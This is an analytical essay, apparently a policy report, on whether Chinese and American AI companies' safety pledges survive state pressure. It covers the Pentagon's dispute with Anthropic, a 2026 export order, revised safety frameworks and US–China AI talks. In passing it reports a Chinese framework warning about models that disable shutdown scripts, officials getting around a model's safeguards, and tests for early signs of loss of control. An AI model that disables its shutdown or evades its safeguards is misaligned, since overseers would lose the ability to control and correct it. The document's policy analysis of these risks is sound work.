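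Ordinary commercial neglect fits the record better. Companies neglecting safety for commercial reasons would publish what attracts customers and leave out what costs money or invites criticism. Chinese developers regularly published benchmark scores for coding and reasoning, so they knew how to report test results. Computing power was also scarce, and Graylin and colleagues note that limited access to leading chips affects safety evaluation as well as training and running models. When a company short of chips uses them for a test that no customer has asked for, it has fewer left for other work. Neglect also explains why signing the Seoul commitments made so little visible difference, and why compliance was patchy outside China too.

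The state still contributed to the neglect. Regulators required extensive tests for forbidden content and none for severe risks, so a company that treated safety as compliance would have assigned its staff to content tests. It would also have become used to reporting to officials and not to the public, as in Zhipu's policy of notifying only a regulator. Officials could have caused this without wanting companies to hide a danger. A secret order to suppress particular findings, such as those about a model's military value, would not appear in this record, but it could hardly account for 813 releases, most of which probably did not interest a security agency.

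The state may have had more to do with the improvement in late 2026 than with the earlier silence. The improvement followed the July meetings and, in most cases, the September publication of Framework 3.0, which includes warnings about models that disable shutdown scripts. Officials had also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and companies that expect binding rules have good reason to get their tests in order first. But over the same months, the models also became much better at hacking and foreign criticism grew, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the state.

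## Whether American companies' pledges are independent of Washington

The argument against Chinese pledges is that Beijing can make a company break its promise, would want to in the cases that matter, and could keep the breach secret. American companies also answer to a powerful state. In 2026 Washington punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models without limits. It also issued an export order that led the company to shut off its two newest models for every customer. But Anthropic could openly refuse the military and sue, and no Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have openly refused or sued its own government.

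### Who prompted the American pledges

American companies made their first joint safety pledge at the government's prompting. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments obtained from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September. Of the nine American companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments, only xAI had not already made these promises to the White House.

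The American companies' pledge therefore did not originate fully independently of the government either. The White House leads a government that regulates these companies and buys from them, much as the ministry behind CAICT helps govern the Chinese signatories. The White House also soon turned part of the pledge into law, in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

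President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House no longer seemed to want safety frameworks, yet Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each published or updated one within weeks, in time for the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, when no law required it. This is fair evidence that the companies had their own reasons for publishing, although they had also made promises to the British and South Korean governments.

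### Orders that American law allows

Several American laws could affect an AI developer, and they differ a good deal in how much a court can do about an order.

| Power | What the government can require | Court review | What the company may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | A secret court approves the general procedures but not each target; a company can challenge an order there | Rough numbers only |
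| National security letters | Customer and billing records, but not the content of messages | No judge approves the letter beforehand; a company can contest it, or its gag order, in court | Usually nothing beyond rough numbers |
| CLOUD Act | Data the company controls, even if it is stored abroad | The government needs an ordinary warrant or court order, which the company can contest | Depends on whether a court imposes secrecy |
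| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders that serve national defence; information about an industry | A company can sue in federal court | No general duty of secrecy |
| Export controls | A licence before foreigners get the technology | Congress exempted most decisions from the usual review of government agencies | No general duty of secrecy |

American surveillance laws come closest to what critics describe in China. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with orders under the law that preceded Section 702 and challenged them in the secret surveillance court. It lost and was threatened with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn for years which company had resisted. An American chatbot company that received such an order today could not tell its users either. American companies have little independence in what they disclose about these orders, though they can publish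 approximate counts.

These laws, however, cover communications and records, and a company could hand over a foreigner's conversations without breaking the Seoul or White House commitments. None of the surveillance powers in the table plainly covers a demand for a copy of a model that a company has withheld. China's intelligence law is broader here because it lets officers take relevant "materials and items".

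The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give the government broader power. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders first, but no court has decided whether it could force an AI developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions, or one it sells to nobody. Export controls can stop a company from supplying a model but cannot make it release one, so they do not directly threaten a promise to withhold a model. They can also limit what a company's foreign employees see, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export.

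American companies have also openly refused government orders. In 2016 Apple would not write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and it fought the order in court until the FBI found another way in and dropped the case.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts, and the government did not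 dispute them.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

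On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

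Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

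The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest American equivalent to what sceptics expect in China. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop limits it had publicly set partly for safety reasons, and threatened it with serious harm if it refused. But neither limit was part of the Seoul commitments, so the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to break its safety pledge.

The two prohibitions were also weaker than a promise to withhold a model, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the terms by technical means, so a military user who broke the contract might never have been caught.

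### Conflicting rulings

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the administration removed the supply-chain labels, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

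| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
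| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The memorandum said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. It also warned of backdoors, but the government later backed away from this claim, and Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for criticising it.

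The D.C. Circuit did not think a backdoor was necessary, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could build in limits that would stop the model from doing what the military needed. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company meant well, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also warned that overly constrained models might shut down during an important operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

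The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives a serious argument behind this ruling. It says that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A general would reasonably want to know before a battle whether a system will refuse an order. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security risk.

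Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She read the law as covering subversion and deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, likewise fears that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a means of coercing contractors.

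In practice, the ruling permits less than Trump and Hegseth announced in February. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's decision still blocks the government-wide ban and the order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

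On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, while Congress's statements point to different threats from the ones the court had in mind. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

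If the decision stands, it could affect safety pledges as well as limits on use. The law concerns products in the government's systems, so it probably doesn't cover a company that has never sold to the Pentagon and withholds a dangerous model from everyone. It is more likely to cover a company that already supplies the military. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Officials might argue that a supplier who withholds its newest model is denying them an upgrade they need, but no court has considered that argument.

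### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released two closely related models on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that restricted sensitive questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, and gave only trusted partners access to Mythos 5. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic announced the order that night and said it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models and reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

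If that report is right, the state was acting as an enforcer. The order did not override a promise to withhold anything. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, and a government that withdraws a model because its safeguards fail is doing what a strict safety framework would require of the company.

The directive was a clumsy way to make a model safer, though, because it sorted people by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a British safety researcher at Anthropic could not have tested it. Chinese officials had much the same priority that summer, when they discussed limiting foreigners' access to China's best models.

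The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. The headline of *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) credits Anthropic's work with the government for the decision. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that customers could expect the models back only after the department gave permission. For those 18 days, the government decided whether Anthropic, a private company, could offer its best products.

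Anthropic complied with the export order within hours, a very different response from the one it gave the Pentagon. Hegseth had given it three days to consider his ultimatum, and it could refuse by giving up a customer. An American company can decline to sell to its government, but it has hardly more freedom than a Chinese company to keep selling a product that the government has banned.

### Similarities and differences between the two systems

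There is a good case that the United States and China are much alike. Both governments can withdraw a model from the market and make business very difficult for a company that displeases them. Anthropic estimated that the US government's measures against it, if they took full effect, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it. Few start-ups could survive that, and a company that expects such treatment may drop its limits before anyone asks.

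Washington also wants powerful hacking models. In April, when Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected partners, it briefed senior officials on the model and gave parts of the government access. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, had begun to deploy it. Anthropic therefore did something close to what sceptics fear a Chinese company will do, which is to keep a dangerous model from the public and give it to an intelligence agency. It apparently did so by choice, while another part of the government was calling the company a threat to national security.

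Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that was later leaked to the press, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since he was criticising a competitor during a dispute. Even so, Anthropic's willingness to refuse is poor evidence about other companies.

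One argument for an important difference is how much outsiders know. Anthropic itself announced its refusal and the export order. Its lawsuits then forced the disclosure of material that officials had kept private, including the memorandum behind the designation and Michael's friendly email. The company had not seen the supporting documents until it sued. Lin could then compare officials' public statements with what they had written privately, and she rejected their explanation.

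Anthropic also had allies who could speak openly. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it, and so did 149 former judges, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of former security officials later urged a rehearing. When a company's supporters can speak openly, a government that wants to punish it has to defend its reasons to people it does not control.

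The closest Chinese examples fall well short of this. Didi, Tencent and Alibaba stalled when civilian agencies requested data, but none of them sued over the requests. Tang Jie of Zhipu argued for open models in an internal memo, before the government had made any decision. Alibaba has sued the US defence department, but that was not a challenge to its own government.

The lack of an open refusal by a Chinese company is more informative than the lack of known secret orders, because a company that refuses in public wants people to notice. Foreign journalists would probably report a refusal even if censors removed the story in China. The more likely explanation is that Chinese executives don't consider open refusal a realistic option, though Chinese agencies may never have made a demand that a developer badly wanted to refuse.

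American companies are considerably freer than Chinese ones to disclose government orders, except when an order forbids it. The difference is smaller in how free they are to keep their pledges against the government's wishes. Anthropic kept both prohibitions, but it needed enough other customers to afford losing the Pentagon's business, and one of the two courts held that the government may lawfully punish the company for its choice. A smaller company, or one that depended on federal contracts, might have given in.

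### Promises that American companies changed themselves

American pledges can also weaken without a government order. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on similar uses. No public evidence shows that officials asked Google to make the change, but the company had a commercial reason. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million and gave similar ones to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

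Google was also slow to publish promised safety documentation, issuing it about three weeks after it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring its public promises. Several Chinese developers have done the same or worse, as the SemiAnalysis count shows, but neither government appears to have caused the delays.

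OpenAI's revised safety framework, released in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The clause also makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on its least careful competitor, which may not have signed any pledge.

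Anthropic made the most important change. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks, so outsiders may learn more than before.

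The argument has some force, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the original promise. The Seoul promise to withhold a model also has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI published their reasons for revising their frameworks, as the commitments require, so the revisions themselves are not breaches. A company can comply with the text by revising its framework before it has a model it would need to withhold, and the promise to stop then restrains it very little.

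Washington had some influence on Anthropic's decision. The company mentioned that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal action on safety had made little progress. If the government had required every developer to stop at the same threshold, Anthropic would not have had its main reason for the change. But this influence falls well short of state direction, since no official is known to have asked for the change.

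Anthropic released the new policy on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the two concerned different matters. The policy covered when Anthropic would train and release new models, and it loosened an earlier promise under pressure from competitors. The Pentagon's demands were about how it could use Claude. Anthropic rejected them two days later and kept its two restrictions, even though the pressure from the state was much more direct than the pressure from competitors.

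## How much credit a pledge deserves

A safety pledge from a Chinese or American company can fail because a government overrides the company or because the company itself weakens the pledge. A foreign regulator, or a bank choosing which model to run, has to decide how much to rely on a pledge before knowing whether either will happen. Some people judge Chinese companies' pledges by Beijing's interests, some judge them by the company's conduct, and some give them no weight until outsiders can check them.

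### Three ways to judge a pledge

Remler thinks Chinese companies have no room to refuse the party. If he is right, a company's pledge is in effect Beijing's, and it will hold for as long as it suits China's leaders. Thorbecke is fairly hopeful, arguing that a leadership obsessed with control has its own reason to prevent runaway AI, even while its officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. Lian Jye Su, of the research group Omdia, is less hopeful about a slowdown. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't jeopardise after years of catching up. The two views are compatible, and judging pledges by Beijing's interests can explain why the same government would enforce one promise and override another.

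Chinese companies have kept their safety pledges unevenly, though companies under the same government should keep them about equally well if the pledges were really Beijing's. Tencent published an 81-page system card for one model, while most Chinese releases have come with no safety disclosure. It is plausible that companies differ only where Beijing doesn't care, and that the differences would vanish if it did. But then treating the pledges as Beijing's works only for decisions in which the state takes an interest, chiefly those about hacking models, and we still have to look at the company to judge its other promises.

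Singer comes closest to treating a Chinese pledge like any other corporate promise. In January 2025 he saw the Seoul and Chinese commitments as part of the same emerging consensus among developers, and hoped that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. On this view, a Chinese company's pledge should earn credit the same way an American company's does, through published frameworks, tests and delayed releases. The American record supports the comparison, because Google published safety documentation late and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training, apparently without a government order in either case.

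The main objection is that good conduct in ordinary years predicts little about how a company would act in a crisis in which the state badly wants a model. Singer himself notes that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western companies do. American records have the same gap, since no developer anywhere is publicly known to have faced a demand for a model it had promised to withhold. But an American company could more often tell the public about such a demand, so its public record is a more complete account of what it has done. A Chinese company with the same record should therefore get somewhat less credit.

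Dong, of Tsinghua University, gives the best case for withholding credit until outsiders can check a pledge, although Dong presents the harshest version of it as Washington's view. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Semafor, was similarly distrustful, saying he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner", but he was talking about negotiations between the governments. The argument for withholding credit is that signing is easy, and a company that plans to break its pledge gains as much from signing as one that plans to keep it, so giving credit for signatures rewards both.

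A pledge can still do some good before anyone can verify it. British parliamentarians could accuse Google of violating the Seoul commitments because Google had signed them, and CAICT had a text to cite when it asked Chinese companies about their safety teams. Supporters of verification can answer that these pledges mattered only once somebody started asking questions. That is a good reason to give a signature little weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring the signature altogether.

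### What a signature adds

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should change the probability of a claim. The change depends on how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose 100 of 200 companies will do what a pledge requires. If 90 of those companies sign it, along with 80 of the other 100, then 90 of the 170 signatories will comply, or about 53 percent. Learning that a company had signed would therefore raise the estimated chance that it will comply only slightly, from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

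Now suppose that some companies postpone a profitable release to fix a danger, and that a company that will comply is three times as likely to do this, say 30 percent against 10 percent. Among the signatories, 27 companies that will comply and 8 that won't make such a delay. The probability that a signatory with a costly delay will comply is therefore 27 out of 35, or about 77 percent. The same result comes from multiplying the odds:

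1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8) × 3 = 3.375, and 3.375 ÷ (1 + 3.375) ≈ 0.77.

| Group | Will comply | Will not comply | Share that will comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Signed | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Signed and made a costly delay | 27 | 8 | 77% |
| Signed and made no such delay | 63 | 72 | 47% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Did not sign but made a costly delay | 3 | 2 | 60% |

In this example, a company that never signed but made a costly delay is more likely to be serious about safety than a signatory that made none. Refusing to sign is also more informative than signing, because most companies sign regardless of what they intend to do. We should be careful about applying this to real companies, because they may have stayed out of a pledge for diplomatic reasons or never had a model dangerous enough to delay.

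A delay is strong evidence only if it costs enough to deter a company that doesn't intend to comply. Zhipu's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights cost it little because it sold access to the model in the meantime, so the ratio for that delay is probably well below three.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that signing doesn't change the chance of a delay, either among companies that will comply or among those that won't. This assumption could easily be wrong, because companies that sign for the sake of appearances might also stage a delay for the same reason. If 20 percent of the non-complying signatories did so, instead of 10 percent, the final probability would be 63 percent. Similar steps by several companies in the same months, such as the system cards and safeguards of late 2026, also count for less than separate pieces of evidence if they all have the same cause.

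These figures estimate whether a company will keep its pledge, but they can't be used to tell who decided that it should. They correspond to the overall chance of compliance in the earlier override model, and that chance already allows for state intervention. Suppose Zhipu had delayed GLM-5.3 because an official told it to. The delay could still be good evidence of future compliance if officials were likely to do the same next time. To learn who made the decision, we would need evidence that is more likely if the company decided than if the state did, or the reverse.

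### Evidence that could show more

Other kinds of evidence could be more informative than a short delay. The table ranks them by how much they could show about whether a company would keep its pledge against the Chinese state's wishes.

| Rank | Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company acts against a stated official wish in order to keep its pledge | Performance |
| 2 | Someone reports a breach | Disclosure, and Beijing's intentions if the state forced the breach |
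| 3 | Foreign evaluators examine a model before its release | Performance and disclosure |
| 4 | Outsiders test released weights | Performance, but only in the absence of state pressure |
| 5 | A state rule makes the pledge binding | Beijing's intentions |

For the first kind of evidence, officials would have to want something specific and the company would have to refuse on safety grounds. For example, a ministry might announce that leading developers should publish their weights to help sell Chinese chips. If a company withheld a model because it had crossed a published safety threshold, and was still in business and in favour with officials a year later, the sceptics' claim about state power would be much weaker. If officials closed the company instead, that would be the clearest evidence so far for the sceptics' claim. No Chinese developer is known to have done anything like this.

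A reported breach would count against the pledge, but it could also show that breaches can become public. If a company announced that an agency had taken a copy of a withheld model, and officials did not punish the company, this would show that Chinese companies have more freedom to speak than their secrecy laws suggest. A leak by an employee would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that secrecy had failed once. After either kind of report, the absence of reports about other companies would be more informative than it is now. A report of an ordinary commercial breach, such as a skipped test, would provide no evidence about the state.

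Foreign evaluators are useful before a release because their findings can still change it. Their access would be most informative if the contract let them publish whatever they found, since Beijing can't instruct a laboratory in London. If the developer needed an export licence to send the weights, the ministry's decision would also be some evidence of Beijing's intentions. A developer's refusal to give access would be harder to interpret. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Anthropic would not give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. A company can have reasons to keep its best model from a rival country without being under state control, and a Chinese developer could have the same reasons for turning away an American laboratory.

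Testing released weights requires no permission from the developer or the state. According to Thorbecke, a Fudan-linked safety laboratory in Shanghai did this with five of the top open-weight models, and could already detect and measure the rudiments of what might lead to humans losing control. Foreign laboratories can repeat such tests, so a developer that publishes weights can't easily misdescribe them for long. But the tests happen after anyone can download the model, and they don't cover models the company withheld or supplied privately to an agency.

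A binding rule comes last because it replaces the company's choice with the state's. It might well come first for someone who cares only whether companies run their tests. Such a rule is plausible. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that Chinese regulation had shifted in 2026 from what AI says to what it does, according to The News International. But the state might not apply even a strict rule to its own agencies, and it could repeal the rule.

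### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Beijing can also make promises about AI directly to another government, and in 2026 it made some very modest ones to Washington. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

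*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the two sides did not discuss export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A dispute over tariffs could therefore harm the arrangement.

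Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists two outcomes on AI. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described these outcomes in nearly the same words but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the title does not limit the talks to systems more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither government had explained which incidents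 would justify using the channel or what the two would tell each other.

Bessent described larger ambitions on 10 November. He expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same report, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

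The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On AI, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only what Xi said, which was that the countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Thorbecke reports that Trump also told journalists, without giving details, that some "joint guardrails" were needed.

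The most specific outcome comes from Bessent, whom AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account does not mention this understanding, so it is unclear how firmly Beijing considers itself bound by it. Xi and President Biden had earlier agreed, as Singer mentions, that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks describe a November session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

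### What a state commitment would change

None of these agreements makes a company's pledge binding. The September text doesn't mention companies, thresholds or required tests, and a government could comply with it by attending meetings and answering calls.

The incident channel could still affect what outsiders learn. Zhipu says it would warn its regulator about a dangerous model, and officials could now pass that warning to Washington. Zhipu would be no freer to speak than before, but that would matter less to the American government if Beijing used the channel honestly. A European bank running the same model might still not be warned.

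A firmer agreement would achieve much more. If Beijing promised Washington that no company in China would publish the weights of a model above an agreed level of hacking skill, it could enforce that promise by refusing licences, stopping releases and punishing executives. These are the same powers that make a company's own pledge unreliable. In the override model, they would make enforcement so likely that it would hardly matter whether Zhipu had been sincere when it signed the Seoul commitments.

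Beijing's intentions would matter more for the same reason. If officials decided to abandon the agreement, they could release every developer from it on the same day, and a company's good record could no longer reassure anyone. North and Weingast's doubts about unconstrained rulers would then apply to Beijing directly. Washington could at least retaliate if Beijing broke its word, for instance with tariffs or chip controls, but a foreign customer of Zhipu has no such means.

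There is some reason to think Beijing would want to keep a promise about loss of control. The researcher Gabriel Wagner, in The News International, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Anthropic's warnings and the Chinese government's. Su thinks China's centralised authority might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could, though Wang cautions that neither government seems prepared for one. Beijing would also watch whether Washington kept its side. An American company could fight restrictions in court, as Anthropic fought the Pentagon, so an American promise would depend more on judges and companies than a Chinese one would.

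Models that can hack are also the hardest case for a state commitment. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from nonstate actors, and China's commerce ministry used the same phrase to justify its export controls in October. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi spoke in September of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Both governments could agree to all of this and still let their own intelligence agencies use the models they kept from everyone else. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would not stop them, because a cyberattack ordered by a human officer would comply with it. To cover the case that worries sceptics most, Beijing would have to promise that its agencies would not demand models that companies had withheld, and give Washington some way to check.
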